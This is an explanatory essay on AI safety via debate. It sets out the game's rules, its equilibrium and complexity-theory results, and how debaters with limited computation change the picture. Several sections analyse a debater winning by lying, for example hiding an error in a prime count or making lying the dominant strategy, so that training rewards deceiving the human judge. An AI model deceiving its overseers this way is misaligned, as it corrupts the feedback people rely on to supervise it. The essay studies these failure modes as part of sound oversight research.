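# AI safety via debate: what its equilibrium theorems prove, and what changes when the debaters have limited computation

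## The debate game and the ideas needed to analyse it

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check for themselves. Two AI systems argue about the answer to a question, a human judge picks the winner, and training rewards the system that won. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018), while working at OpenAI.

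Debate is a proposal for scalable oversight, the problem of giving an AI system accurate feedback when its work is too complex for the people supervising it. For an easy task, a person can show the system what to do. For a harder one, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip, nobody can demonstrate the motion, but anyone can recognise a good attempt and reward it. For still harder tasks, the person cannot tell good work from bad, because a long proof or a research plan may contain a flaw too subtle to notice. A second AI system could point out flaws, but its objections might themselves be flawed, and someone would have to point that out too. Irving and colleagues treat this chain of objections and counter-objections as a game between two players.

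### The rules

The simplest version has five rules.

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which debater won.
5. The game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one debater gains the other loses. Each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

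The judge also needs an instruction, for instance to give the win to whoever said the most useful true thing. Under these rules each debater picks its own answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood. Experimenters, including Irving and colleagues, nevertheless often assign one debater to lie so that they can see who wins. After training, the system can stop after rule 2 and give its answer, because the argument is only there to produce a reward. To save human time, a separate model trained to predict human verdicts can judge most of the training debates.

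Many of the later theorems concern a version of the game for yes-or-no questions in which the debaters have different roles. The first debater, Alice, answers yes or no, and the second, Bob, attacks or assesses her answer. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) defines the game so that the judge then gives Alice a payoff between −1 and 1, and Bob receives its negative.

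### Why one line of argument can be enough

Irving and colleagues explain the idea with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped here would side with Bob. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one debater has no further argument that would change the judge's mind, and resigns.

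The judge in this debate never hears about Bali's beaches, or about how pleasant Alaska is in summer. The debaters also can't change the subject. If Alice had answered the Bali proposal by switching to Hawaii, she should lose, because the switch concedes that Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska. It is also enough to show a flaw in one of the opponent's arguments, even if the opponent made several, which human debaters may find odd.

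All the possible debates about a question form a tree, in which each statement branches into the possible replies to it. The full reason for the right answer is the whole tree, which is enormous. With ten possible statements at each of six turns, there are a million different debates. The judge reads only one of them, six statements long, but this can be enough because the debaters choose which one. If Bob knows the tree, he chooses the statements that lead to the strongest attack on Alice's answer, and if her answer survives that attack, it would have survived his weaker ones as well.

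The board game Go works the same way. A novice cannot tell whether an opening move was good, but can count the score at the end. If two strong players play on from that move, the final score is evidence of how good the move was.

The argument for debate assumes that both debaters play as well as they can, or nearly so. Beth Barnes, who ran early debate trials with human debaters, told the podcast host Daniel Filan in an interview that a transcript in which one side wins is evidence for that side's answer only if the opponent raised the relevant criticisms. Suppose Bob had proposed Bali, no expedited passport service existed, and Alice never thought of the passport. The transcript would contain no objection to Bali, even though the judge couldn't get a passport in time to go.

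### The claims in the 2018 proposal

Irving and colleagues rest the usefulness of debate on one central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If it is true, they hope for three further things:

- In every Nash equilibrium of the game (roughly, whenever neither debater can do better by changing its approach alone), both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can.
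- Some version of gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a neural network step by step, finds approximate equilibria, and training remains stable near them.
- At equilibrium, the debaters are about as capable as AI systems trained with no safety measures.

People sometimes run these together, but they need different evidence.

Whether lying is harder than refuting a lie depends on the judge and the subject. Irving and colleagues call it an empirical question for any particular setting, and trial debates with human judges can test it. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out the argument a developer would have to make before relying on a debate-trained system. They suggest comparing human verdicts with known answers in fields such as mathematics, but warn that good results there may not carry over to fields without known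 answers, where debate would be most useful.

Experiments can find a dishonest equilibrium but cannot show that none exists, so the claim that every equilibrium is honest needs a proof. Such a proof applies only to the kind of judge it assumes. Kovařík and Carey (2019) gave a formal version of the claim in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*. They measure how far the winning answer is from the truth, and call a debate truth-promoting if this distance is zero under every equilibrium strategy.

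Such proofs don't show whether training gets anywhere near an equilibrium. To assess this, Buhl and colleagues would examine the training run to see whether further training has stopped bringing improvement and whether the debaters are avoiding strategies that would have earned them more reward. They say that nobody yet knows how to establish the second robustly. The theory also describes perfect play, while training reaches approximately optimal play at best. Irving and colleagues hope that debaters close to an equilibrium will miss some arguments but won't try to mislead, and admit that this hope is "far from a solid argument".

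We can assess capability by comparing debate-trained systems with systems trained in other ways. Irving and colleagues grant that a model may need extra capacity to defend an answer that it could otherwise just give. They reply that ordinary training often needs auxiliary networks too, and that looking for objections to one's own view is a good way to think. They also argue that answers nobody can explain may be too untrustworthy to want, which accepts that debate-trained systems may be less capable but defends the trade-off.

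### Problems, judges and guarantees

Theorists study debate using computational complexity theory, which sorts yes-or-no problems into classes by how the resources needed to solve them grow with the size of the input. Three of these classes matter most for debate.

*P* contains the problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the input length, such as its square or cube. Deciding whether a number is prime is in *P*.

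*NP* contains the problems where every "yes" answer has a short proof that a polynomial-time program can check, even if the proof is hard to find. One example is deciding whether a number has a divisor between 2 and a given limit. Finding such a divisor may take a very long time, but a single division is enough to confirm it.

*PSPACE* contains the problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. One example is deciding whether the first player can force a win in Go when the number of moves is limited. A program can try every line of play in turn while storing only the current one, so it needs little memory even though the search takes an extremely long time.

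Each class contains the one before it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* explains, NP is conjectured to be larger than P, but nobody has proved it. The same is true of PSPACE and P. Results about how far debate extends what a judge can decide therefore depend on a belief that nearly all specialists hold without proof.

Irving and colleagues draw an analogy between three ways of training and the three classes. Having a person supply the right answers corresponds to P, having a person check proposed answers corresponds to NP, and having a person judge a debate between perfect players corresponds to PSPACE. They prove the last correspondence in their main theorem, which assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

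In that theorem the judge is a polynomial-time program. Nobody can write human judgement down as a program, so later theorists add an *oracle*, a black box that answers any single question in one step. A program checking a contract might ask the oracle whether a clause is ambiguous, and the reply stands for what a person would say. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) lets the debaters consult the oracle too. A real person has to answer the judge's questions, whereas a debater's questions represent the model drawing on what it has learned about how people judge. The number of questions the judge asks is therefore the number of human judgements each debate requires.

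A set of debate rules should provide two guarantees. *Completeness* means that if Alice's claim is true, she can win by arguing honestly, whatever Bob does. *Soundness* means that if her claim is false, Bob can beat her, or at least keep her expected reward low. Suppose Alice claims that a number is not prime, and the rules require her to name a divisor other than 1 and the number itself. If the number is 91, she can name 7 and win whatever Bob says, as completeness requires. If the number is 97, which is prime, Bob can refute any divisor she names by doing the division, as soundness requires.

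Both guarantees are necessary, because a judge who always sided with Alice would give perfect completeness but no soundness. When the debate involves chance, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras state the guarantees as probabilities. The judge accepts a true claim with probability at least *c* if Alice is honest, and a false claim with probability at most *s* if Bob is honest, where *c* is above one half and *s* is below it. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict widens the gap between *c* and *s*.

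### Three kinds of equilibrium

In game theory, a strategy is a complete plan for what to do in every situation the game might reach. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

Kovařík and Carey point out that once both debaters have stated their answers, the rest of the debate has a definite value, which is the payoff each side expects if both argue as well as possible. This simplifies the analysis, because the choice of answers becomes a small game with those values as its payoffs.

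Suppose there are two possible answers, one true and one false, and that the true answer beats the false one when both debaters argue as well as possible. The table gives Alice's payoff, and Bob's is the negative of hers.

| | Bob gives the true answer | Bob gives the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice gives the true answer** | 0 | 1 |
| **Alice gives the false answer** | −1 | 0 |

A cell is an equilibrium if neither player can gain by switching answers alone. If both give the false answer, Alice can raise her payoff from 0 to 1 by switching to the truth. If only one player is truthful, the other can raise their payoff from −1 to 0 by switching. If both are truthful, whoever switches drops from 0 to −1, so this cell is the only equilibrium.

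Honesty is also a *dominant strategy* in this game, meaning that it does at least as well as any other strategy whatever the opponent does. Alice scores higher in the top row than in the bottom row in both columns (0 rather than −1, and 1 rather than 0), so she can choose the truth without knowing anything about Bob.

But the table has this equilibrium only because of the assumption behind its payoffs. If the judge finds a lie more convincing than the truth, the 1 and the −1 swap, and in equilibrium both debaters lie. If the judge cannot tell truth from lies and every payoff is 0, all four cells are equilibria, and three of them have at least one liar. The definition of equilibrium does not favour the truth, so any advantage for honesty has to come from the judge and from the arguments the debaters can find.

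In a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy, anticipating that the other, the follower, will see it and play a best response. Suppose Alice defends a false claim with a two-part argument and must put an error in one part, while Bob has time to inspect only one. If Alice leads, Bob sees which part she chose, inspects it and wins. He still has no dominant strategy, because the part he should inspect depends on where she put the error. If they choose simultaneously, the only equilibrium is for each to pick a part at random, and Bob misses the error half the time.

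This difference matters a lot for soundness, because a dominant strategy for Bob works against every dishonest Alice, while a Stackelberg guarantee means only that each dishonest Alice loses to some strategy of Bob's, which may depend on hers. The 2025 protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues has a Stackelberg guarantee, because their proof constructs Bob's strategy from Alice's, which must therefore be fixed first. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) obtain dominant strategies with a different protocol. They describe the Stackelberg condition as technically much weaker, and say that dominant strategies are also easier to train towards.

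None of these definitions limits how much computation a strategy may use. If the debaters can choose any strategy, Bob can find every flaw in Alice's argument. A real debater is a program with limited computation, so Bob may not find a flaw in the time he has. Buhl and colleagues therefore require that honesty be the best strategy in a debate game at equilibrium, and that this still hold for debaters with realistic limits on computation. The 2018 theorem addresses only the first requirement. It is an open question which of the claims made for debate still hold when the debaters are real programs.

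## Why optimal play can decide every problem in PSPACE

Irving and colleagues prove their main theorem for a judge that is a computer program, *H*. The program reads a question *q* and everything the debaters have said, runs for polynomial time, and outputs 1 for yes or 0 for no. One debater, Alice, wants a 1, and the other, Bob, wants a 0. Their statements must have polynomial length, but the debaters can compute for as long as they like. The number of statements in the debate determines which questions this judge can settle.

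### One statement at a time

With no statements, the judge decides alone by computing *H*(*q*). The problems it can decide this way are those in P.

Now let Alice make one statement, *x*. The answer is yes if some statement makes the judge output 1:

∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*) = 1

The symbol ∃ means "there is". This is NP, with Alice's statement as the short proof that the judge checks.

If Bob may reply with a statement *y*, Alice needs an opening that holds up against every reply:

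∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1

The symbol ∀ means "for every". Problems of this form make up the class Σ₂P, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. One such problem is to decide whether some smaller circuit does the same job as a given one. Alice shows the judge a smaller circuit. If it has 100 input wires, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, so the judge can't compare the two circuits on all of them. But unless the circuits agree on every input, Bob can name one where they disagree, and the judge can check it by running both.

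The holiday question has the same form, provided the judge can rank any two destinations. Alice names a destination, and Bob wins if he can name a better one, so Alice can guarantee a win only by naming the best destination.

Each further statement adds one more symbol to the front of the formula.

| Statements | The answer is yes when | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | *H*(*q*) = 1 | P |
| 1 | ∃*x*₀ *H*(*q*, *x*₀) = 1 | NP |
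| 2 | ∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁) = 1 | Σ₂P |
| *n*, a fixed number | ∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, …, *x*ₙ₋₁) = 1 | ΣₙP |
| polynomially many | the same formula, with *n* growing with the length of *q* | PSPACE |

As with P and NP, specialists expect each class in the table to be larger than the one above it, but have no proof.

### Theorem 1 and the fact it borrows

Theorem 1 states that for any problem *L* in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play decides *L* in a debate with polynomially many statements.

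The proof takes two sentences because Irving and colleagues take the hard part from Michael Sipser's textbook *Introduction to the Theory of Computation*. Sipser shows that every *L* in PSPACE has a polynomial-time program *H*, and a polynomial number of turns *n*, such that the answer to *q* is yes exactly when the long formula in the table is true. The debate uses *H* as its judge.

If the answer is yes, the formula is true, and Alice can force a win. She has an opening statement that keeps the formula true whatever Bob replies. After each reply she has another statement that does the same, until *H* outputs 1. If the answer is no, the formula is false, and Bob can force a win. Whatever Alice states, he has a reply that keeps the formula false, until *H* outputs 0.

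The debater with the correct answer has a dominant strategy, one that beats every opponent. Bob doesn't need to know Alice's plan in advance, which a Stackelberg guarantee would require. Completeness and soundness both hold with no probability of error.

The lecture slides *Computational Complexity* (Goldberg, 2022) describe a game in which two players take turns setting the variables of a logical formula to true or false. Suppose the formula is "*x*₁ is true, and exactly one of *x*₂ and *x*₃ is true", and Alice wants it to come out true. If Alice sets *x*₁, Bob sets *x*₂ and Alice sets *x*₃, she wins by making *x*₁ true and giving *x*₃ the opposite value to *x*₂. If Bob moves last instead, he wins by giving *x*₃ the same value Alice gave *x*₂. Checking who has won is easy once all the variables have values, but deciding in advance who can force a win is as hard as any problem in PSPACE,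 because a fast program can translate every such problem into a formula game. The judge in Theorem 1 can do this translation and then check the final position.

To see why every problem in PSPACE translates into a game, we can start with a program that uses 100 bits of memory. A snapshot is a full record of that memory at one moment, including the program's place in its instructions. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible snapshots, or about 10³⁰. A program that eventually finishes cannot return to an earlier snapshot, since it would then loop forever, so it finishes within 2¹⁰⁰ steps. After that, we can let it stay in its final state.

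Alice claims that the program ends with a yes. The judge cannot run it for 2¹⁰⁰ steps, so Alice states the snapshot at the halfway point. Bob picks the half of the run that he says is wrong. Alice states the snapshot halfway through that half, Bob picks again, and after 100 rounds a single step remains. The judge runs that step from Alice's snapshot before it and checks whether the result matches her snapshot after it.

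If Alice's claim is false, at least one half must be false, because if the program got from the start to her midpoint and from her midpoint to the yes, her whole claim would be true. So Bob always has a false half to pick. If her claim is true and she reports the real snapshots, both halves are true every time and the final check succeeds.

Each midpoint corresponds to an ∃ in the formula, and each choice of half to a ∀. Bob's choice keeps the debate short, because without it Alice would have to justify both halves, then four quarters, and eventually all 2¹⁰⁰ steps. Irving and colleagues suggest treating ordinary arguments that seem to need many steps the same way, with one debater stating the conclusion of the first half and the other choosing which half to discuss.

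Debates of this kind cannot decide problems outside PSPACE. A program with polynomial memory can work out who wins under perfect play, just as it can for Go with a limited number of moves. Irving and colleagues therefore write the result as an equation, DEBATE = PSPACE.

The halving trick only works for processes without randomness. If each step of a simulation involves a coin flip, Alice can claim that every flip came up heads, and no single step will look wrong, although the whole run is very unlikely. The theorem still holds if the question fixes all the random outcomes beforehand, but Irving and colleagues doubt that practical systems could learn to play that version, especially for chaotic processes. They leave finding a natural protocol for random simulations as an open problem.

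### A debate about the primes up to 100

Irving and colleagues also use halving to count prime numbers. There are 25 primes up to 100. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26.

In each round, Alice splits the disputed range in two and states how many primes each part contains. The judge checks that her two numbers add up to her previous claim. Bob then names the part whose count is wrong. Alice can choose which count includes the extra prime, so the table shows just one way the debate could go.

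| Round | Disputed range and Alice's claim | Alice's split | True counts | Bob names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–100: 26 | 1–50: 15; 51–100: 11 | 15; 10 | 51–100 |
| 2 | 51–100: 11 | 51–75: 6; 76–100: 5 | 6; 4 | 76–100 |
| 3 | 76–100: 5 | 76–88: 3; 89–100: 2 | 2; 2 | 76–88 |
| 4 | 76–88: 3 | 76–82: 2; 83–88: 1 | 1; 1 | 76–82 |
| 5 | 76–82: 2 | 76–79: 1; 80–82: 1 | 1; 0 | 80–82 |
| 6 | 80–82: 1 | 80–81: 1; 82: 0 | 0; 0 | 80–81 |
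| 7 | 80–81: 1 | 80: 0; 81: 1 | 0; 0 | 81 |

After seven rounds, Alice is committed to the claim that 81 is prime. The judge finds that 81 is 9 × 9 and declares Bob the winner. Over the whole debate, the judge has done seven additions and tested one number. If Alice had claimed 25 and split her counts correctly, she would have passed the final test whichever parts Bob named.

Bob had to know much more than the judge. It is not enough for him to know that the true total is 25, because this tells him that one of the parts is wrong but not which one. He also needs the true count for at least one part. In round 1, for instance, he could know that there really are 15 primes up to 50, in which case the error must be in 51–100. In the later rounds, it would be enough to know the following:

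- Round 2: there are 6 primes from 51 to 75.
- Round 3: there are 2 from 89 to 100.
- Round 4: there is 1 from 83 to 88.
- Round 5: there is 1 from 76 to 79.
- Round 6: 82 is not prime.
- Round 7: 80 is not prime.

Together with the first fact, these cover every number up to 100 except 81, which the judge tests. Bob has in effect done the entire count. If he had named parts at random, he would have traced Alice's error to 81 only once in 128 debates. In the others, she could have won by telling the truth from his first mistake onwards.

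For the primes up to 2¹⁰⁰, the debate takes 100 rounds and the judge still tests only one number. But Bob's first move requires the exact number of primes in a range of 2⁹⁹ numbers, and the theorem assumes he knows it, however much computation that takes.

### Older results about games and judges

The mathematics behind Theorem 1 is much older than debate. Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer, in *Alternation* (1981), studied a machine that can branch into several continuations at each step. Some branching points accept if at least one continuation accepts, and others accept only if all of them do. The weblog Computational Complexity (2006) describes this as a game in which one player chooses the continuation at the first kind of branching point and the other player chooses at the second. The machine accepts if the first player can force it to. Machines of this kind that run in polynomial time can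 decide exactly the problems in PSPACE, which are those an ordinary machine can decide using a polynomial amount of memory.

Chandra and colleagues proved that these machines, running in polynomial time, decide exactly the problems in PSPACE. The snapshot argument above is theirs, adapted from an earlier one by Walter Savitch. They also showed that replacing a program that uses *s* bits of memory takes about *s* rounds. Each round takes about *s* steps, because it involves writing down a snapshot, so the total number of steps grows as *s*². In our example, Alice states 100 snapshots of 100 bits each. They also showed that limiting how often the machine can switch between the two kinds of branching gives the levels of the polynomial hierarchy. Every row of the first table was therefore known by 1981. Irving and colleagues added the idea of treating the two players as AI systems in training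 and the judge as the source of their reward.

Chandra and colleagues also describe the same machine without players, as one that starts a separate process for each continuation, waits for the answers, and combines them. Irving and colleagues compare this kind of recursion with amplification, a training method in which a person splits a question into subquestions, an AI system answers them, and the person combines the answers. Irving and colleagues expect debate and amplification to have similar capabilities in theory, since polynomial-length games and polynomial-depth recursion both give PSPACE. But debate can need fewer levels. If the judge can compare pairs of destinations, two statements are enough to find the best holiday, while amplification needs more levels as the list of destinations grows.

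In all these games, both players see everything. Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian (1997) studied what a judge gains by hiding information from the players. In their refereed games, two provers with unlimited computing power argue for opposite answers before a judge who can toss coins. The judge can, for example, ask one prover a question without the other ever learning of it (*Class Description*, an online catalogue entry).

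This makes the judge more powerful. Gutoski and Watrous's *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers* credits Feige and Kilian with showing that polynomially many turns are then enough for every problem in EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. EXP contains PSPACE, and most specialists think it is larger. The proof builds on the algebraic technique used earlier to show that a randomised judge can check any PSPACE claim with only one prover. If the judge's coin tosses are public, the two-prover game can decide only the problems in PSPACE. Another entry of *Class Description* credits Feige and Kilian with showing that one round of private questions and answers is already enough for PSPACE.

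Debate is limited to PSPACE because both debaters see everything, not because there are only two of them. Questioning the debaters separately could in principle raise this limit, but the 2018 rules don't include this.

### How much of the debate the judge reads

A debate of polynomial length can still be too long for a person to read. Even in the small prime debate, the judge had to read all seven splits to check the sums.

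Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995) proved in *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* that a judge can decide any problem in PSPACE while reading only a constant number of bits of a debate, however long the debate is. The judge chooses which bits to read by tossing O(log *n*) coins, which is at most a fixed multiple of the logarithm of the input length *n*. To make this possible, the two debaters write their moves in an error-correcting code, and one of them finishes by adding proofs that the judge can spot-check. The judge always accepts a true claim and accepts a false one at most half the time. Repeating the check makes that error as small as desired.

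In *Debate is efficient with your time* (February 2026), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues define the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no function as the fewest bits the judge must read for the honest debater always to be able to force the right verdict. The judge tosses no coins, reads one bit at a time, and can use what it has read to choose the next bit. The count includes bits of both the input and the debate, whereas the 1995 result doesn't count the input bits its judge reads. The transcript can be any length.

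Their main theorem is that the functions with debate query complexity O(log *n*) are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. The "/poly" means that the program may also use a polynomial-length advice string that depends only on the input's length. The advice is necessary because the definition allows a completely different judge for each input length, while an ordinary PSPACE program has to work for all lengths.

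To show that O(log *n*) bits are enough, Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a technique called cross-examination:

1. Alice and Bob hold an ordinary debate of the kind in Theorem 1, but the judge does not read it yet.
2. The judge's program is equivalent to a circuit with some number *m* of logic gates. Alice writes down the value of every gate when the circuit runs on the input and the debate.
3. Bob names one gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. If the final gate gives the verdict to him, he can name that one instead.
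4. The judge reads Bob's choice, which takes log₂ *m* bits, and then three more bits: the value of that gate and of its two inputs.

If Alice should have lost the ordinary debate, she must either admit it at the final gate or write down a false value, which Bob can point to. If she should have won, she can fill in every gate correctly, leaving Bob no error to point to. Since *m* is polynomial in *n*, the total of log₂ *m* + 3 bits is O(log *n*), or 23 bits for a circuit with a million gates.

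For the converse, suppose the judge reads only O(log *n*) bits. Across all possible sequences of answers, the judge can look at only polynomially many positions, so the debaters can shorten the transcript to polynomial length. A polynomial-size table can then list where the judge looks next after each answer. With that table as advice, the game becomes a polynomial-length debate with a polynomial-time judge, so the function is in PSPACE/poly.

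The same counting gives a lower limit on how many bits the judge must read. A judge who reads *k* bits can reach fewer than 2ᵏ places, so if the answer depends on every bit of the input, as it does for "is the number of 1s even?", *k* must be at least about log₂ *n*. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that coin tosses barely help, since a randomised judge with an error of at most one third still needs at least log₂ *n* − 3 bits. The constant number in the 1995 result is consistent with this limit because it doesn't count the bits the judge reads from the input.

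They illustrate the theorem with a million-bit input, for which they say about 20 queries are enough however complex the problem. That figure leaves out the constant in O(log *n*). If the number of gates in the judge's circuit is the square of the input length, their bound is 43 queries. A higher power would make it larger, though the queries would still cover only a tiny part of the debate.

Proving that many problems need more than this would be difficult. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that a function in NP with query complexity of at least log₂ *n* + 6 would need circuits with at least 8*n* gates. The best proven lower bound for an explicit function is about 5*n*, so even raising it to 8*n* would be a breakthrough in circuit complexity.

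These results save time only for the judge. The paper's definition still gives both debaters unlimited computation, and in the prime debate Bob would still have to do the whole count. Its open problems include whether logarithmic reading is still enough when the debaters have limited computation, and what happens when they don't know the judge's program, in which case Alice could not write out its gates.

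### What Irving and colleagues claimed for the theorem

Irving and colleagues describe their complexity results as "analogies only". They don't expect any practical machine learning method to solve every problem in PSPACE. They also say that better models should remove two simplifying assumptions, that the judge never makes a mistake and that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

A system trained only on answers that a person supplies or checks is limited to what that person can work out or verify alone. Theorem 1 shows that a judge of the same ability can reward correct answers to much harder questions by watching two strong opponents argue. "AI safety via debate" therefore claims that, in theory, supervision need not limit the system, and that the limit can instead be the capacity of the models and our ability to train them.

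## What a limit on computation does to the equilibrium

The proof of Theorem 1 relies on unlimited computation whenever a debater chooses what to say next. If the formula is false, Bob always has a reply that keeps it false, but the proof gives him no practical way to find it. To test a reply, he must work out whether he could still win after making it, which is the same kind of question with one fewer statement left. If ten statements of 100 bits each remain, the debate can continue in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways, too many for a debater with limited computation to search.

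Finding a flawed subclaim may take far more computation than Alice needed to write the subclaims down. Li and colleagues note that this doesn't matter if both debaters can solve every problem in PSPACE, but call it "a serious obstacle" for debaters with limited computation.

### Counting primes without enough time

Suppose the debaters disagree about the number of primes up to 2²⁰⁰. The best counting method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly the square root of that limit in steps, or about 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10³⁰. At a billion steps per second, the count would take about 40 trillion years.

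Suppose Alice has the true counts and Bob does not. She adds one prime to the total, and in each round she includes the extra prime in her count for one half of the disputed range. Bob can only guess which half, and as in the debate about the primes up to 100, one wrong guess loses him the debate. His chance of still disputing a false count after *d* rounds is therefore 2⁻ᵈ, which is 1 in 1,024 after ten rounds and about one in a million after twenty.

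Bob can stop guessing once the range is short enough to count directly. If he can count 2⁴⁰ numbers, about a trillion, he has to guess only in the first 160 rounds. His chance of catching Alice is then 2⁻¹⁶⁰, or about 7 × 10⁻⁴⁹, and no feasible number of repeated debates would make catching her likely.

The result is different if Alice can't count the primes either. She has to estimate, so nearly all her figures for large ranges will be slightly wrong. Bob can pick halves at random until the range is short enough to count, find that her figure is off, and follow the error down to a single number. But he would beat her the same way even if she were trying to be honest, because she doesn't know the exact counts. The judge isn't deceived, but doesn't learn how many primes there are.

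Irving and colleagues say that debate relies on the two debaters being about equally strong, and suggest using the same network for both. In the prime debate, equal strength protects the judge because Alice needs the true counts to confine her error to one half, and if her opponent can't compute them, neither can she. But equal strength is not always enough. Using numbers that are hard to factor, Alice can make a flawed argument in which neither she nor an equally strong opponent can locate the flaw.

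### Limited computation and hidden information

Debate is formally a game of perfect information because both debaters see every statement. Irving and colleagues point out that limited capacity can make it behave like a game with hidden information. Alice's figures and the rules of arithmetic determine which half is false, but Bob can't do the computation needed to find out, so the answer is effectively hidden from him.

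*Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) illustrates the value of a hint with a secret worth a million dollars, locked in a safe whose combination is 40 binary digits long. In the standard theory, the first 20 digits are worth nothing because they don't reveal the secret. In practice, they are worth a lot because they cut the search from about a trillion combinations to about a million. Similarly, a Bob with limited computation could win the debate if he were told which half is false, whereas an unlimited Bob could work that out himself.

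### The restricted game

We can analyse limited debaters by restricting the strategies they may choose from. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) give Alice one finite set of strategies and Bob another. A set might contain every language model of a given architecture and size. Each player chooses a strategy from their own set, the game draws a question at random, and the judge computes the payoffs. Nash equilibrium means the same as before, except that players can switch only to strategies in their own set, even if better ones exist outside it.

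The players have to choose their strategies before they see the question. For any single lie, some program can refute it with very little computation, because someone could write the right replies into the program in advance. Halpern and Pass make the same point about testing whether a number is prime: for one particular number, the best program just prints the right answer without calculating anything. Such a program is no use on other questions, so a limit on computation only matters when a strategy has to deal with many questions and must work out its replies.

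Removing a strategy that takes a lot of computation can reverse the equilibrium. Suppose each debater can give either the true answer or a false one. The false answer comes with a long argument containing one flaw, and the judge accepts the argument unless the opponent reaches the flaw by halving it twice. A truthful debater can either *check*, by doing the large computation that locates the flaw, or *guess*, which finds it one time in four. A guesser facing a liar wins a quarter of the time and loses otherwise, for an average payoff of −½. If both debaters give the same answer, they draw. The table shows Alice's payoffs.

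| | Bob tells the truth and checks | Bob tells the truth and guesses | Bob lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice tells the truth and checks** | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Alice tells the truth and guesses** | 0 | 0 | −½ |
| **Alice lies** | −1 | ½ | 0 |

With all three strategies available, both debaters tell the truth in every equilibrium. A debater who lies even some of the time has a negative average payoff against an opponent who checks, but could get at least 0 by checking too.

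Now suppose checking takes more computation than either debater has, which removes the first row and the first column. If Bob guesses, Alice gets ½ by lying and 0 by guessing. If Bob lies, she gets 0 by lying and −½ by guessing. Lying is now the dominant strategy for both debaters, so the only equilibrium is for both to lie, even though the question, the judge and the true answer haven't changed.

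If only Bob loses the ability to check, Alice still doesn't become honest. Her best strategy is to lie two thirds of the time and check the rest, which earns her ⅓ on average whatever Bob does. Always checking and telling the truth would earn her nothing against a guesser.

### Not finding an answer and not defending one

Sometimes neither debater can find the answer, which makes debate less useful, but the debaters can still be honest about it. Irving and colleagues would have the judge reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that it is justified. Suppose the debaters are discussing who would win a board game, and the debate has room for 100 moves. Alice says the game would take too long to settle. They then play it, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to hold out. Alice has justified her claim unless Bob wins within 100 moves.

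The judge has to be strict about claims of ignorance, because debate would be useless if "nobody can know" always won. Developers would notice if debaters claimed ignorance too often, but they might miss a case where Alice should have admitted ignorance and Bob couldn't show it.

A more dangerous failure occurs when a debater knows the answer but can't defend it. In the smaller game above, both debaters can give the true answer, but training would teach them not to, because it loses to an argument they can't refute. Irving and colleagues compare the two outcomes when they ask whether people will understand the debates: "Honest ignorance is fine; successful lies could be disastrous."

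*Debate Update*, BlueDot Narrated's audio version of a 2020 post by Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, states their ultimate goal as a way to learn anything that a machine learning model knows. By this standard, debate has failed if the model knows the number of primes up to 2²⁰⁰ and training rewards it for giving a different number, but not if the model doesn't know the number.

Finding out that a debater is lying may not be enough to fix this. Irving and colleagues suggest letting each debater read the other's activations, the numbers the other's network computed at earlier turns. They expect this to make deliberate lies trivial to discover "if not to refute". Bob would know that Alice was lying, but he would still need an argument the judge could follow.

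To prove what a debater knows, theorists need a definition of knowing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) require one strategy in Alice's set that, for nearly all questions, correctly answers the question and every subquestion her decomposition could lead to. Under this definition, a debater who is sure that an argument contains a flaw but can't say where does not know enough.

They need this condition for completeness, since Alice can't be expected to defend a true claim if she doesn't know the answers to the subquestions. Their soundness guarantee doesn't depend on it, so Bob must be able to keep Alice's reward for false claims low even when she has split them into subquestions that neither debater can answer. If no suitable argument is available, their protocol may reject a true claim, which they accept as the safer kind of error.

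### How theorists model limited players

The simplest approach is to set a fixed time limit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) limit the honest debaters to polynomial time but put no limit on their opponents. An honest debater must be able to win within the limit against any opponent, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the debaters being equally strong. The researchers regard this requirement as a formal version of the idea that telling the truth should be easier than lying. Earlier theory had left open whether a liar gains an advantage when computation is limited.

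If a task, such as counting the primes up to 2ⁿ, has no known polynomial-time algorithm, nobody can write down an honest strategy that meets the limit. We can also infer little from a polynomial bound about which questions a particular neural network can answer.

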